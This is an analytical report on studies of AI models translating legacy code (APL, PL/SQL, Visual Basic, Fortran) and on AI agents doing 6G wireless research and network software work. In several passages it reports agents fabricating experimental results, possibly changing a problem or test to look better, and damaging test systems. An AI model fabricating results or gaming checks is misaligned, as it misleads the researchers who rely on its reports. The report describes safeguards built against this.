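Krishna and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Mixtral scored roughly the same as a model about three times as large used without further training. They preferred fine-tuning Mixtral because a smaller model costs less to run for a large number of developers, though repeated retraining would reduce that saving.

Ericsson didn't fine-tune the 8x22B model because it would have taken too much computing power, so the experiments don't show how much fine-tuning helps a stronger model. If fine-tuning had added eight points again, the model would have scored 0.74, which would suggest that customization is valuable even for strong models. If the model could already match most of Ericsson's coding style using the two examples in its prompt, the gain might have been only one or two points. The choice between a customized Codestral and a current general model depends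 on much the same question.

The eight-point gain may understate what training can do for Ericsson's in-house language. Mixtral already knew Java and only had to learn one company's way of writing it, while a model that has never seen the in-house language has much more to learn. On the other hand, Ericsson had thousands of finished test blocks to train on, and it may have far fewer old routines paired with reliable modern versions. Krishna and colleagues suggested continued pre-training, which needs only the code itself, as a next step. Forge now offers it.

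Mixtral ignored the exceptions even though the information was in its prompt, which is probably the best argument for customization in any of these studies. But newer models follow long prompts better, and the engineers didn't report that fine-tuning solved the problem. They worked entirely in Java, and none of these Ericsson studies measured how well a model translates old code into another language.

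## Tests of AI translation of legacy code

Researchers elsewhere have measured how well language models translate old code, and their results depend heavily on what they count as success. The easiest requirement is that the new program compiles. Passing tests is harder, since the program must return the right outputs for the chosen inputs. Producing code that engineers would keep is harder still, because it must fit the rest of the new system, be readable enough to maintain, and do everything the old program did, including things nobody wrote a test for.

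### From compiling to passing tests

In *Neural Code Translation of Legacy Code*, Ramadan, Borchani and colleagues (2026) translated APL into C# and found that far more translations compiled than passed their tests. Several of them work at the Danish software company SimCorp. APL, which dates from the 1960s, uses single symbols to operate on whole tables of numbers, so one line can replace many lines in an ordinary language. For example, one short APL function checks whether some values occur in a collection, and it accepts a number, a list or a table. C# code must specify in advance which of these it will receive, so a translation needs a separate method for each combination.

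The researchers tested how well AI models could translate 49 APL utility functions from a production system into C#. The models were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3, which the researchers fine-tuned on 1,066 examples. A translation counted as a full success if it compiled and passed all its test cases. Given only the APL code, GPT-5 wrote C# that compiled for all 49 functions, but only 10 passed all their test cases.

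| What the model received | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemma 4, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| APL code only | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| Code and method signature | 25 | 28 | 23 |
| Code, signature and description | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| All of these, plus test feedback | 35 | 39 | 38 |

*Functions out of 49 that passed every test.*

A method signature gives the types of a function's inputs and outputs. The researchers used an ordinary parser to extract this information from comments in the APL code, and it more than doubled GPT-5's score. Many of the first failures apparently came from wrong guesses about types, which a short program could prevent.

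The descriptions helped less. A model first explained the APL function in English, then translated it using both the code and the explanation. When the same model did both steps, one to three more functions passed. But when GPT-5 used descriptions written by the weaker Qwen3, only 21 of its translations passed, four fewer than with no description.

For the last row of the table, the researchers showed the model its compiler errors and failed tests, including the expected outputs, and let it try up to five times. The same tests apparently decided the final score, so the model could have adjusted its code to those cases while still getting others wrong. The researchers don't mention a separate set of tests that would reveal this. With only 49 functions, the difference between 38 and 39 is also too small to be meaningful.

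Most failures were functional errors, in which the program runs but returns the wrong answer. APL normally counts positions from 1 and C# from 0, so a translation can easily pick the neighboring item. Compiler errors and crashes were less common and easier for the models to repair.

*CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026) tested eight fairly small open models, including Codestral, the model family that Mistral customized for Ericsson. The tests covered 12 language pairs. The source languages were Go, Java and Python, and the targets were those three plus C# and Rust. Most of the tasks came from programming contests. A translation counted as successful if it ran and gave the expected output on every test.

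Codestral translated 56.3 percent of the programs correctly, compared with 27.5 percent for the next best model. After one round of repair using error messages and failed tests, it reached 70.3 percent. The researchers tested the 2024 version, which has 22 billion parameters, and compressed it to run on their own machine, so newer versions may do considerably better.

Before repair, 13.9 percent of Codestral's translations didn't compile, 20.2 percent crashed or ran out of time, and 9.6 percent gave wrong output. Most of the weaker models' failures were compilation errors. Codestral succeeded about 77 percent of the time when translating into Java but only 42 percent when translating into Go, whose compiler rejects code even for unused variables and imports.

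The measured success rate depended partly on how code was extracted from the model's output, rather than on the quality of the translation. Codestral often surrounded its code with explanations, which a compiler can't process. When Kowalczuk and colleagues removed only the formatting marks around the code, the success rate was 23.7 percent. A better extraction script raised it to 56.3 percent without any change to the model. A company that gets poor results from a brief trial of a model may be seeing the same problem.

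Contest programs are also short and self-contained, while new code at a bank has to work with the bank's own libraries. This was the main difficulty in *LegacyTranslate* (Moti, Soudani and van der Kogel, 2026), a test on code from a financial institution that is moving a system of about 2.5 million lines of PL/SQL to Java. The researchers took 68 modules, averaging 102 lines, for which engineers had already written Java versions and tests. They translated the modules with Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, and ran the results inside the production framework.

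When the model was given only the old code, none of its translations compiled. It wrote generic Java that didn't use the institution's base classes and internal functions, much as Mixtral had invented method names in Ericsson's experiment. Adding three random examples of earlier translations raised the compilation rate to 1.5 percent. Using the three most similar examples instead raised it to 45.6 percent, with a test-pass rate of 30.9 percent.

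Moti and colleagues then added an agent that looked up relevant internal functions and another that used compiler errors to repair the code. The compilation rate rose to 52.9 percent and the test-pass rate to 33.8 percent. Five more modules compiled, but most of the improvement had already come from choosing good examples, which existed only because engineers had migrated those modules by hand. A team with no migrated modules may gain more from carefully translating a varied first batch than from adding agents.

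All of these groups used models weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Better models will presumably make fewer syntax errors and fewer mistakes about types, but they will still lack information about any internal library that isn't in their training data or input.

### What engineers would keep

*Leveraging LLMs for Automated Translation of Legacy Code*, the PL/SQL study from 2025, seems to concern the same 2.5-million-line system. *Leveraging LLMs for Automated Translation of Legacy Code* includes a measure that comes closer to an engineer's judgment:

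success rate = share of generated code preserved × share of tests passed

The success rate is the share of a file that engineers keep multiplied by the share of its tests that it passes, so a file with 80 percent kept and 75 percent of tests passed scores 60 percent. Across ten files, the average was 42.5 percent when the prompt contained all nine other files as examples and 50 percent when it contained only the most similar ones. Individual files ranged from 0 to 87 percent. Engineers tended to change less of the code when the prompt contained all nine files, but the code tended to pass more tests when it contained only the most similar ones.

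The measure is useful because a good result on one part cannot make up for a complete failure on the other. But it is a poor guide to how long the work takes, since an engineer may keep 99 percent of a file and still spend two days finding the faulty line.

Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*. Alves maintains a program for managing shopping malls, written in Visual Basic 6, a language whose development tools Microsoft stopped supporting in 2008. The researchers asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6, to move 12 of the program's features to C#. The agent could compile and correct its code, but nobody helped it during a run or asked it for improvements afterwards.

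Before the test, Alves listed 331 business rules and database operations in the old code. The new code reproduced 70 percent of them. The figure was 92 percent for six simple features, 81 percent for four of medium complexity and 47 percent for the two most complex. A second engineer independently checked the 160 business rules and agreed with Alves on 149.

Of the 100 items that failed, 94 were missing and six were implemented incorrectly. The agent had left out whole neighboring functions, such as data imports and reports, as well as individual checks and database operations, even though it had access to the old code.

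In one case, the old program saved a purchase request, emailed the managers who had to approve it, and kept the request pending until they did. The new program saved the request but did not contact anyone, so a purchase could bypass approval. A test that checked only whether the request had reached the database would have passed. An engineer reading the new code would also see nothing wrong unless they knew it should send an email.

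The agent reproduced 92 percent of the rules in a 4,158-line price negotiation feature but only 67 percent in a 926-line brand list, so size alone doesn't explain what it missed. The negotiation rules were together in well-organized classes, while the brand list depended on a filter hidden in the code for a form. This is worrying for old telecom software if decades of fixes have scattered its special cases across many files.

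The 12 runs took 59 minutes and cost about $50. The features contained about 36,000 lines of old code, so a first pass over a million lines at the same rate would cost about $1,400. Even a hundred times that could be small compared with the cost of a long manual migration. Checking the result costs much more than generating it, so a model that omits less is worth a higher price per token.

*COBOL-Coder* (2026), a study of models for COBOL, reports that the models were most effective when people worked with them as they would with a junior developer. The model writes a draft, and people refine it through compiler checks, tests and code review. The Visual Basic results support this, but also indicate that reviewers need a list of what the old program does, because without one they can only review what the agent included.

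### Languages that models have hardly seen

PL/SQL, Visual Basic and even APL have public manuals and examples. Outside researchers can't test models on a language that only Ericsson has, but they can use languages so new that very little of them appears in training data.

In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) tested four models on Gleam and MoonBit, two languages that reached their first stable releases in 2024. The models had to write small functions from English descriptions. On 227 hard tasks, they solved 59 to 89 percent in Python and Java but at most 1.1 percent in Gleam and MoonBit. They scored higher on easy tasks, partly because some simple code looks the same in many languages. For example, the expression for the volume of a cube is the same in MoonBit and Java.

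Most of the failed programs had syntax errors in the new language. For GPT-4o, which did best on average, these errors made up about two-thirds of the failures. The models had probably learned how to solve many of the problems but couldn't write the solutions in valid syntax.

The researchers tried teaching a language through the prompt, either by supplying five similar functions as examples or by retrieving relevant parts of the documentation. Examples worked slightly better overall and prevented more syntax errors. But with either kind of help, even the best model solved only about 2 percent of the hard Gleam tasks and 12 percent of the hard MoonBit tasks.

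Training worked better. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter, instruction-following version of Qwen 2.5 Coder on functions and their descriptions raised its score on hard tasks from 0.4 to 3.0 percent in Gleam and from 0.9 to 10.9 percent in MoonBit. After continued pre-training, the base version scored 12.5 percent in Gleam and 25.9 percent in MoonBit. One likely reason is that continued pre-training can use every file and the whole manual, while fine-tuning needs functions with descriptions. For MoonBit, continued pre-training used 13.7 million tokens and fine-tuning used 0.5 million.

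A base model predicts code but hasn't learned to follow instructions, so Giagnorio and colleagues combined two sets of changes to its parameters:

final model = base model trained on the new language + (instruction model − original base model)

For example, a parameter might be 0.50 in the original base model and 0.56 in the instruction-following version. Training on Gleam changes the base value to 0.47. Adding the 0.06 difference between the two original versions gives 0.53, which includes both changes. This step takes almost no compute, and it raised the hard-task scores to 26.1 percent in Gleam and 32.6 percent in MoonBit. An 8-billion-parameter model given the same treatment also did better than a fine-tuned model four times its size.

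The amount of data is encouraging for Ericsson, because a large legacy system may well contain 13.7 million tokens, or roughly 1.4 million lines of code at about ten tokens per line. Continued pre-training needs no finished translations, so it looks like the best first step for an in-house language.

It is less clear that training would beat a good manual in the prompt of a current model. The models in this comparison were fairly old, and they received retrieved passages of documentation that a smaller model had summarized. Gleam's complete documentation came to about 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of the Opus 4.6 version that Alves and colleagues used. A model with that window could read the entire manual along with many complete programs.

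*Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5, on Cangjie, a language released in 2024 for the HarmonyOS operating system. Most of the models were unusable without help. Among single-prompt methods, providing a 2,146-token syntax guide gave the best accuracy for the number of tokens used. The best agent scored higher by reading documentation, running the compiler and revising its code, but it used 10 to 120 times as many tokens as a single prompt.

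Cheng and colleagues deliberately left out training, and the Gleam and MoonBit experiments didn't include an agent with a compiler. The evidence therefore favors training a small model over giving the same kind of model modest help in the prompt, but it doesn't show whether a small trained model would beat a leading agent that has the full manual. The APL results suggest the two could be close, since the fine-tuned Gemma model almost matched Claude Opus 4. However, Ramadan and colleagues didn't report Gemma's score without fine-tuning, so the gain from training is unknown.

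A bigger limitation of all the experiments with new languages is that the models had to write the unfamiliar language, while Ericsson needs a model that can read it and write a common one. Reading is probably easier. According to *COBOL-Coder*, general models can often turn COBOL into reasonable Java but have much more trouble writing good COBOL. The near-zero scores for Gleam and MoonBit therefore probably underestimate how well a model would do Ericsson's task.

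However, mistakes in reading the old code are harder to notice. The compiler usually rejects bad Gleam, but if a model misreads an old routine, as it might with a PLEX signal, and writes valid C++, the compiler accepts a program that does the wrong thing. Cheng and colleagues saw a related problem when they had models translate Python into Cangjie. In some cases the models did worse when given Python code than when given an English description, because they used Python patterns in Cangjie.

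### Mistral's Fortran migration

In September 2026, Mistral described how its engineers had moved 40,000 lines of a reservoir simulator from Fortran 77 to C++ for a European energy operator. The program had no test suite, and its documentation was scattered among old PDFs and code comments, so the engineers first built parity tests.

First, they added instructions to the Fortran program that saved its internal state at chosen points. A test could then load the saved inputs into the new C++ module, run it and compare its results with the Fortran program's. The operator's engineers selected the most important intermediate values. Checking those as well as the final output makes it much easier to find where two long calculations start to differ.

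Mistral's example is a routine that estimates the density of gas in each cell of the simulated reservoir. It starts from a density in a table and adjusts it for pressure:

density = table density + slope × (pressure − table pressure)

In one run, the Fortran program gave a density of 42.71834, which the engineers used to check the C++ version. The other numbers are not public, but a table density of 40, a slope of 0.2 and a pressure 13.5917 above the table's value would give this result, since 40 + 0.2 × 13.5917 = 42.71834.

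The two versions of the routine are structured too differently for an engineer to compare them line by line. The Fortran version loops over all the cells, reads its inputs from memory that the whole program shares, and writes the results back there. The C++ function handles one pressure at a time and returns the density, leaving the loop to the code that calls it.

Even this small example could go wrong. The Fortran routine reads the table row number from shared memory, while the C++ function looks up the row for each pressure. If the old program used one row for all the cells, the new one could use a different row in some of them. If that row had a table density of 42.1, a slope of 0.19 and a table pressure 10 units higher, the result would be 42.1 + 0.19 × 3.5917, or about 42.78242. The parity test would then fail, even though both formulas look reasonable.

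One matching number is weak evidence that a translation is correct, so the tests need to cover many cells, pressures and operating conditions. Engineers also have to decide how close two results must be to count as a match, because different compilers can round intermediate values differently. In *LLM-Assisted Translation of Legacy FORTRAN Codes to C++*, Ranasinghe, Jones and colleagues (2025) rounded numbers to four decimal places before comparing the outputs of the old and translated programs. By that standard, 42.71834 and 42.71829 would match, but 42.78242 would not match either of them.

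The next step was to document the code. In a conventional Fortran program, the main program calls routines that call smaller ones, forming a tree. Mistral's engineers extracted this tree with a parser and used more than a hundred agents to document it, starting with the routines that call no others, so that agents working higher up could use the descriptions of everything below. The agents could also search the old PDFs, and another agent regularly reviewed their work and scheduled corrections.

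It took three attempts to find a good way to translate the code. In the first, each agent translated one routine on its own, and the agents worked unsupervised for a week. The resulting program worked, but it was essentially Fortran written in C++. The shared memory had become global variables, and the old jumps between lines were still there. Such code would pass parity tests but be almost as hard to maintain as the original. Because each agent handled only one routine, none was well placed to redesign the data that many routines shared.

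For the second attempt, the engineers formed teams in which one agent planned, another wrote code, a third tested it and a fourth reviewed its quality. The code was much better. But when a team hit a difficult bug, it tried a few fixes and then got stuck, with no person available to help and no other way to get outside knowledge.

The third attempt put a person in charge of agents that wrote, tested and reviewed the code one module at a time. Each module had fewer than about 10,000 lines of Fortran. The agents proposed a C++ design, which one of the operator's engineers had to approve before the work was split into smaller tasks. People also reviewed the finished code and asked for changes until they accepted it. The code was as good as the second attempt's, and people could help when the agents got stuck.

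Mistral could have declared success after a week, with its first attempt, if parity tests had been its only measure. It needed the later attempts because the customer wanted a program that its staff could maintain.

### From a reservoir simulator to telecom software

The Fortran project makes it more plausible that Mistral can help with a large migration, but one project isn't enough to estimate a success rate, and companies tend to publish the projects that went well. Mistral also gave no figures for the hours its engineers worked, how often they had to help the agents, or how many errors they found later. The 40,000 lines were only the first part of a 300,000-line program, though they covered its core functions. Mistral's claims about the customized Codestral for Ericsson are even less detailed.

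Mistral acknowledged that the simulator was a favorable case because it was self-contained and the engineers could run it. Ericsson can presumably run its old software too, since it was still maintaining or migrating that software. Some of it may need special hardware or an emulator, which would make each test slower and more expensive, but the basic method should still work.

Parity testing is harder when the software handles many events at once. A simulator like Mistral's should give the same result whenever it starts from the same data, but in a network the result can depend on which request the program handles first, as with the two calls competing for one free line in PLEX. Eight independent requests can arrive in 8! = 40,320 orders, so engineers can't test every order for every routine.

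Testers could record the order in which the old system handled events and make the new one follow it. That would test the logic, but not whether the new program keeps events in a safe order on its own. To test ordering, they would need to let the order vary and check rules instead of exact outputs. For example, if two calls compete for the same line, the rule would allow either call to get it, but not both.

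Even a lot of testing can miss rare timing errors. If an error occurs once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 independent runs have only about a 9.5 percent chance (1 − 0.9999^1000) of triggering it. The new program must also meet its deadlines on the real hardware under full load, and a parity test that compares only values doesn't check this.

Ericsson's in-house language would also make the documentation stage riskier. The agents in the Fortran project used models that had been trained on public Fortran code. A model that hasn't been trained on a language may write fluent but incorrect descriptions of its routines, and agents higher up the tree would build on those mistakes. GPT-5's lower score with Qwen3's descriptions of APL suggests that bad documentation can be worse than none. Engineers should therefore check the descriptions of the lowest-level routines carefully before agents use them elsewhere.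 A customized Codestral may be most useful at this stage, since it could be trained on the language before it explains or translates anything.

The routines might not form a tree. If Ericsson's language works like PLEX, a chain of signals can return to the routine where it started, and the agents would have no obvious bottom to start from. Engineers could group routines that exchange many signals and migrate each group together, but they would have to understand the old system well enough to choose the boundaries. If only a few people at Ericsson still understand it that well, their time will limit the speed of the migration much more than how fast the agents write code.

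## Experiments with AI agents in 6G research

Neither Ericsson nor Mistral has said what their AI-assisted 6G research consists of, and neither appears to have published an experiment in which an AI agent did wireless research. Other groups have published such experiments, including the chip makers NVIDIA and NXP and several universities. Their main experiments used models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

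### What 6G researchers do

6G researchers design algorithms, such as one that lets a base station separate the signals of several phones. They compare these algorithms in simulations, build prototypes of the promising ones, and write proposals for the standard. *Agentic Wireless Optimization* (2026), an overview of the field, mostly covers the early part of this work. It describes agents that turn a problem stated in words into equations, run numerical solvers, and write and revise algorithms.

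In late 2026, 3GPP, the partnership that writes the standards for mobile networks, is still comparing candidate technologies for 6G as part of its Release 20. It plans to write the first binding specifications in Release 21 and finish them around 2029, in time for commercial networks from about 2030. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that decides which technologies officially count as 6G, plans to accept candidates from 2027. Researchers can still influence the main design choices, but a method that takes two more years to validate may miss the first version of the standard.

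### An agent that searches for radio algorithms

In April 2026, NVIDIA researchers tested whether agents could design such algorithms on their own. *The AI Telco Engineer* (Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which one language model proposes five ideas for solving a problem. Four agents work separately on each idea, so that a good idea isn't rejected because of one bad implementation. Each agent has 20 minutes to write a program, run it through a scoring tool, read the score or error message, and try again. The first model then reads summaries and scores from all the rounds so far and proposes five more ideas, which can be new or can refine or combine earlier ones.

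Ten rounds give 200 attempts in a little over three hours of agent time. The agents can run the scoring tool but can't edit it, so they can't raise their scores by changing the test. The researchers ran each task once with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and once with its open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B.

Two of the three tasks were about channel estimation. A radio signal bounces off buildings and arrives along several paths, which strengthens it on some frequencies and weakens it on others. Phones therefore send pilots, symbols whose values the base station knows in advance. The base station can compare the pilots it receives with those known values to estimate how the channel changed the signal, and then correct the data around the pilots.

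Suppose a phone sends pilots with the value 1 in time slots 2 and 11, and the base station receives 0.80 and 0.50. The simplest method draws a straight line between these two estimates. In slot 5, this gives

0.80 + (5 − 2) / (11 − 2) × (0.50 − 0.80) = 0.70

But the pilots were noisy, and the true value in slot 5 is 0.60. The estimates for the two neighboring frequencies are 0.58 and 0.60. GPT-5.4's best algorithm for the first task ends with a smoothing step that gives each data position's own estimate a weight of 0.16 and each neighbor's a weight of 0.42:

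0.16 × 0.70 + 0.42 × 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.60 ≈ 0.61

The correction can decide whether the base station reads the data correctly. If the phone can send either 1 or 3 and sends 3, the base station should receive 1.80, but noise might reduce this to 1.30. Dividing by 0.70 gives 1.86, which is closer to 1, while dividing by 0.61 gives 2.13, which is closer to 3. (Real channel values are complex numbers, because the channel also shifts the signal's phase.)

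Smoothing helps only where the channel is similar at neighboring frequencies. If the true value had been 0.70, smoothing would have made the estimate worse. The agent settled on weights that worked in the simulator, so how well the algorithm works on real channels depends on how accurately the simulator models them.

In the first task, the algorithm received no statistics about the channel. Both models' algorithms clearly beat the straight-line method, including on a simulated rural channel that the search hadn't used, but that baseline is fairly easy to beat. GPT-OSS had the lower error rate when the signal was weak, even though more of its programs crashed. Aït Aoudia and colleagues think this may be because GPT-5.4 responded more slowly and so completed about 22.5 percent fewer steps in its 20 minutes.

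In the second task, the models received statistics on how the channel varies over time, across frequencies and between antennas. A strong method already exists for this case, the linear minimum mean square error (LMMSE) filter, which weights the measurements to minimize the average squared error. Both models produced variations of this filter that matched its performance but did not improve on it. The researchers suggested that the models may have lacked creativity, but added that the problem may have left little room for improvement. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since the full LMMSE filter is already the best linear method when the statistics are accurate.

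The third task was link adaptation, in which the base station decides how many bits to pack into each transmission. If it packs too few, it wastes capacity, and if it packs too many, the phone can't decode them. The agents had to write a controller that kept failures below 10 percent, using only information about whether earlier transmissions had succeeded. The scoring tool replayed 50 simulated trips through Munich, each lasting 1.5 seconds, and the final comparison used 50 other trips.

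The baseline was outer loop link adaptation, a standard method that aims for a slightly higher data rate after each successful transmission and a lower one after a failure. The researchers had tuned it for the task, and it achieved 3.42 bits per second per hertz. GPT-5.4's controller reached 3.54, a gain of 3.4 percent, while GPT-OSS's was 0.6 percent below the baseline. All three kept failures below the limit on every trip. A 3.4 percent gain would be valuable to operators, who pay a lot for spectrum, but this result comes from one run in one simulated city.

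By July, largely the same group had used GPT-5.5 on two harder problems, described in *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues, 2026). Each search took about four days on 16 graphics processors (GPUs) and cost about $2,500 in language model fees.

The first problem was to design an equalizer, which separates transmitted symbols that the channel has mixed together, for OTFS, a signal format suited to fast-moving users. The search produced 1,890 working programs. The one the researchers selected had on average 55 percent of the reference method's error rate and took 2.17 milliseconds per frame, compared with 7.76 for the strongest conventional method. This comparison was fairer than the one in the first task in April because the competing methods had gone through the same automatic tuning. However, the simulation assumed that the receiver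 had perfect information about the channel, which real receivers don't have.

The second problem was receiving data without any pilots. Pilots took up 2 of the 14 time slots in the conventional system used for comparison, so removing them leaves about 17 percent more room for data. The known method for this type of signal was a neural network whose workings are hard to interpret, but the search found an ordinary algorithm that also works. The channel rotates the pattern formed by the allowed signal values, and because that pattern has no symmetry, the receiver can work out how far it has turned. The algorithm matched the neural network on two channel models that the search hadn't used, though it was slower, at 1.23 milliseconds against 0.69. The researchers knew of no published method that the model could have copied, so the lack of novelty they reported in April no longer looks like a general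 limit.

### Building and testing network software

Engineers also spend a lot of time implementing features that somebody has already specified. In *GENESIS*, Aghayev, Elkael and colleagues (2026) at Northeastern University in Boston had agents add such features to OpenAirInterface, an open-source program for running 5G networks. 6G prototypes will probably need similar work.

A user of GENESIS asks for a feature in a few sentences and names the relevant standards documents. Agents look up the requirements, find where the code must change, and write the new code. They test it first in simulation, then on real equipment with artificial radio channels, and finally over the air with real radios and modems. Errors from each stage go back to the agents. Ready-made scripts handle routine jobs such as starting a base station, and automatic checks can block an unsafe command before it reaches the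 equipment.

The first feature was a counter that reports the average number of phones connected to a cell. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, GENESIS succeeded in all five trials, with a median time of 44 minutes and a median cost of $28. With the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded in three of five. Claude Code, running on its own with the same models, scripts and test equipment, failed every time. A trial counted as a failure if the agent damaged the test system, for example by deleting essential software, or ran out of context before finishing.

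Five trials are too few to rule out a true success rate much lower than 100 percent. A system that works 55 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). But the contrast with Claude Code is large, and the model was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the instructions, the division of work and the staged tests. Ericsson could build all of these around a Mistral model.

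The second feature, conditional handover, was harder. In an ordinary handover, the network sends a phone the command to switch cells at the moment it should switch, and a phone on a fast train may lose its connection before the command arrives. In a conditional handover, which 3GPP standardized for 5G, the network sends the instructions in advance and the phone switches once the signal meets a set condition. The agents had to combine information from four standards documents and change several parts of the software, which took almost four hours and cost about $103.

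In simulation, the new handover worked in every run at speeds up to 200 kilometers per hour. Ordinary handover failed in 20 percent of runs at 60 kilometers per hour, 60 percent at 120 and all of them at 200, with five runs at each speed. In the over-the-air test, someone pushed a commercial modem across a laboratory on a cart at walking speed. That test showed that the code works with a real modem, but the benefit at high speed has been shown only in simulation.

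People approved the agents' plan before any coding began, chose the radio condition that triggers the handover, and reviewed the results before those results entered the system's knowledge base. If a stage failed, the agents stopped and waited for a person. Aghayev and colleagues designed a part of GENESIS that would test new research ideas and draft proposals for 3GPP, but they had not yet run it from start to finish.

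They found that a substantial feature in OpenAirInterface takes 74 days on average from the first code change to inclusion in the stable version. That time includes review by other developers and probably a lot of waiting, so comparing it with 44 minutes would be misleading.

### From an algorithm to a chip

In October 2026, researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and NXP tried to run NVIDIA's OTFS equalizer on a commercial chip for processing radio signals, but it didn't fit in the chip's memory. Mittag, Brechtel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic AI for the 6G Physical Layer*, calculated that the equalizer's description of the channel needed about 63 megabytes, while the chip had about 28 kilobytes available. NVIDIA's search had rewarded accuracy and speed on a GPU, but not low memory use. To continue, the researchers shrank the signal grid from 4,096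 cells (64 × 64) to 32 (8 × 4).

An agent running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then implemented the NVIDIA equalizer and four conventional ones. For each, it wrote a reference version in Python, a slow but correct version in C, and a fast version built around the chip's own instructions. The fast versions took 154 to 1,693 times fewer processor cycles than the slow C versions. The agent did most of this work in a simulator of the chip and used the real chip only at the end.

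The researchers also asked the agent to design its own equalizer to suit the chip. NVIDIA's version solves a set of equations from scratch in each round of calculation, which is slow on this hardware. The agent's version does the slow part once and reuses the result with quick corrections. It needed 34,010 cycles per frame, 13.9 percent fewer than the 39,520 for NVIDIA's version, and used about a fifth of the available time. Its measured error score was slightly better, 0.51 against 0.56, but each score had a margin of about ±0.15, so the two are best treated as equal.

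All twelve programs (a slow and a fast version of each of six equalizers) took exactly as many cycles on the chip as in the simulator. Of 120 further runs with random inputs, 113 passed. The test generator had rejected the inputs for six of the others, and in the remaining run the output fell outside the numerical tolerance, but no confident bit decision changed.

People chose the chip, collected its manuals, prepared the test tools and wrote the task descriptions. After that they did very little. In the seven phases for which transcripts survive, their only input was eleven messages telling the agent to continue.

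Mittag and colleagues did not measure power consumption or the time needed to move data in and out, and no program ran in a live radio system. They also had no engineer do the same work for comparison, so the study doesn't show that the agent saved money. On such a small grid, the old LMMSE method was the fastest at 18,318 cycles, and its error score of 0.65 also falls within the margins, so a practical engineer might well have chosen it.

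### Checking the research

The tests on the chip uncovered mistakes in the test software. One script counted missing software packages as skipped cases and reported success, so a run that had tested nothing appeared to pass. An agent that relies on such a script can quickly produce wrong results.

Agents that write whole research papers can go wrong in more ways. They can simulate a different problem from the one in their equations, compare their method with a weak alternative, or claim more than their results support. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *WARA*, a system meant to prevent these errors. It takes a topic in wireless resource allocation, such as how to divide transmission power among users, and produces a paper with code and graphs.

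WARA checks each stage before the next begins. Once the equations pass, for example, it freezes them so that an agent can't quietly change the problem later because the results are disappointing. It also checks that the code uses the solver specified in the method instead of a shortcut. Every curve in a graph must come from a saved table of results. If something fails a check, WARA sends it back to the agent responsible, which has a limited number of attempts to fix it.

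Guo and colleagues had another language model, Kimi K2.6, grade three sets of ten papers on a 100-point scale. WARA's papers averaged 68.5, compared with 37.4 for papers that GPT-5.5 wrote from a single prompt and 81.4 for published papers from an IEEE journal. WARA also used GPT-5.5, so the gain over the single prompt came from the system around the model.

But the single-prompt papers contained results from experiments that nobody had run. They scored 0 out of 20 for evidence, compared with 13.0 for WARA, which accounts for about 42% of WARA's 31.1-point overall lead. The comparison therefore mainly shows that a paper is better if its author runs the experiments. Removing WARA's safeguards one at a time would have been a more useful test. Kimi also graded only the finished papers, so it could easily have missed a programming error that produced plausible curves.

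WARA's own example paper illustrates the problem of weak baselines. Its method chooses both which antennas serve each user and how much power they use. The paper's only baseline adjusts the power but keeps the choice of antennas fixed, so WARA's method was almost certain to do better. The checks confirmed that the code had run the planned comparison, but they couldn't make the comparison demanding.

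*Exploiting LLM Agents for Trustworthy AutoResearch in Wireless Communications* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a later article with the same lead author, extends the approach to wireless research in general. It calls for independent programs to check the agents' work and for people to control the important scientific decisions. It also recommends that each claim be traceable to its assumptions, code and data, and that the agents record failed attempts as well as successful ones.

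The record of failures is especially important when agents try hundreds of algorithms. Suppose 20 methods are no better than the baseline, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking better by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. A reader who sees only the winner can't tell that it won by luck. NVIDIA's use of new trips for the final link adaptation test protects well against the same problem.

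The researchers tried their system on a study of how to sense a drone's position and orientation by radio. With help from experts, it produced a paper that scored about as well as related IEEE papers, or better. The score covers the combined work of agents and experts, so it doesn't measure how good the paper would have been without the experts or the safeguards.

### From simulation to a 6G network

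A simulation predicts real performance well if it includes the constraints that apply in practice. The simulator of NXP's chip modeled processing time exactly, so the agent's optimizations could be trusted before anyone tested them on the hardware. NVIDIA's simulation left out memory, and its best equalizer couldn't run on NXP's chip. Ericsson designs its own radio chips, so it could add memory and processing limits to the scoring tool from the start.

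Radio conditions are harder to model accurately. Standard channel models describe typical streets or countryside, but a real site may have unusual reflections, interference from other cells and imperfect amplifiers. An agent that tries hundreds of programs on one channel model will tend to find programs that suit that model. Testing on other channel models reduces this risk. Both NVIDIA studies included such tests for channel estimation or pilotless reception, but neither included over-the-air tests of its algorithms.

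How much agreement a new algorithm needs depends on what it changes. Standards specify the signals that phones and base stations exchange, but manufacturers mostly decide how to process them. Ericsson could put a better channel estimator or link adaptation method into its base stations without its competitors' agreement, much as it already sells AI features for 5G networks. I expect agents to produce usable results here first, since a small gain in simulation could go straight to field tests.

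Pilotless reception is different because phones would have to send a new kind of signal. Phone makers, chip makers, operators and rival equipment makers would all have to accept it. They would need to see good simulation results, since 3GPP members compare proposals using agreed simulation models, but they would also consider cost, patents and compatibility with what they have already built. OTFS faces a similar obstacle, because 3GPP has taken OFDM, the signal format of 4G and 5G, as its starting point for 6G. An agent can shorten the weeks of programming needed for a proposal, but it probably can't speed up the negotiations that follow, which take years.

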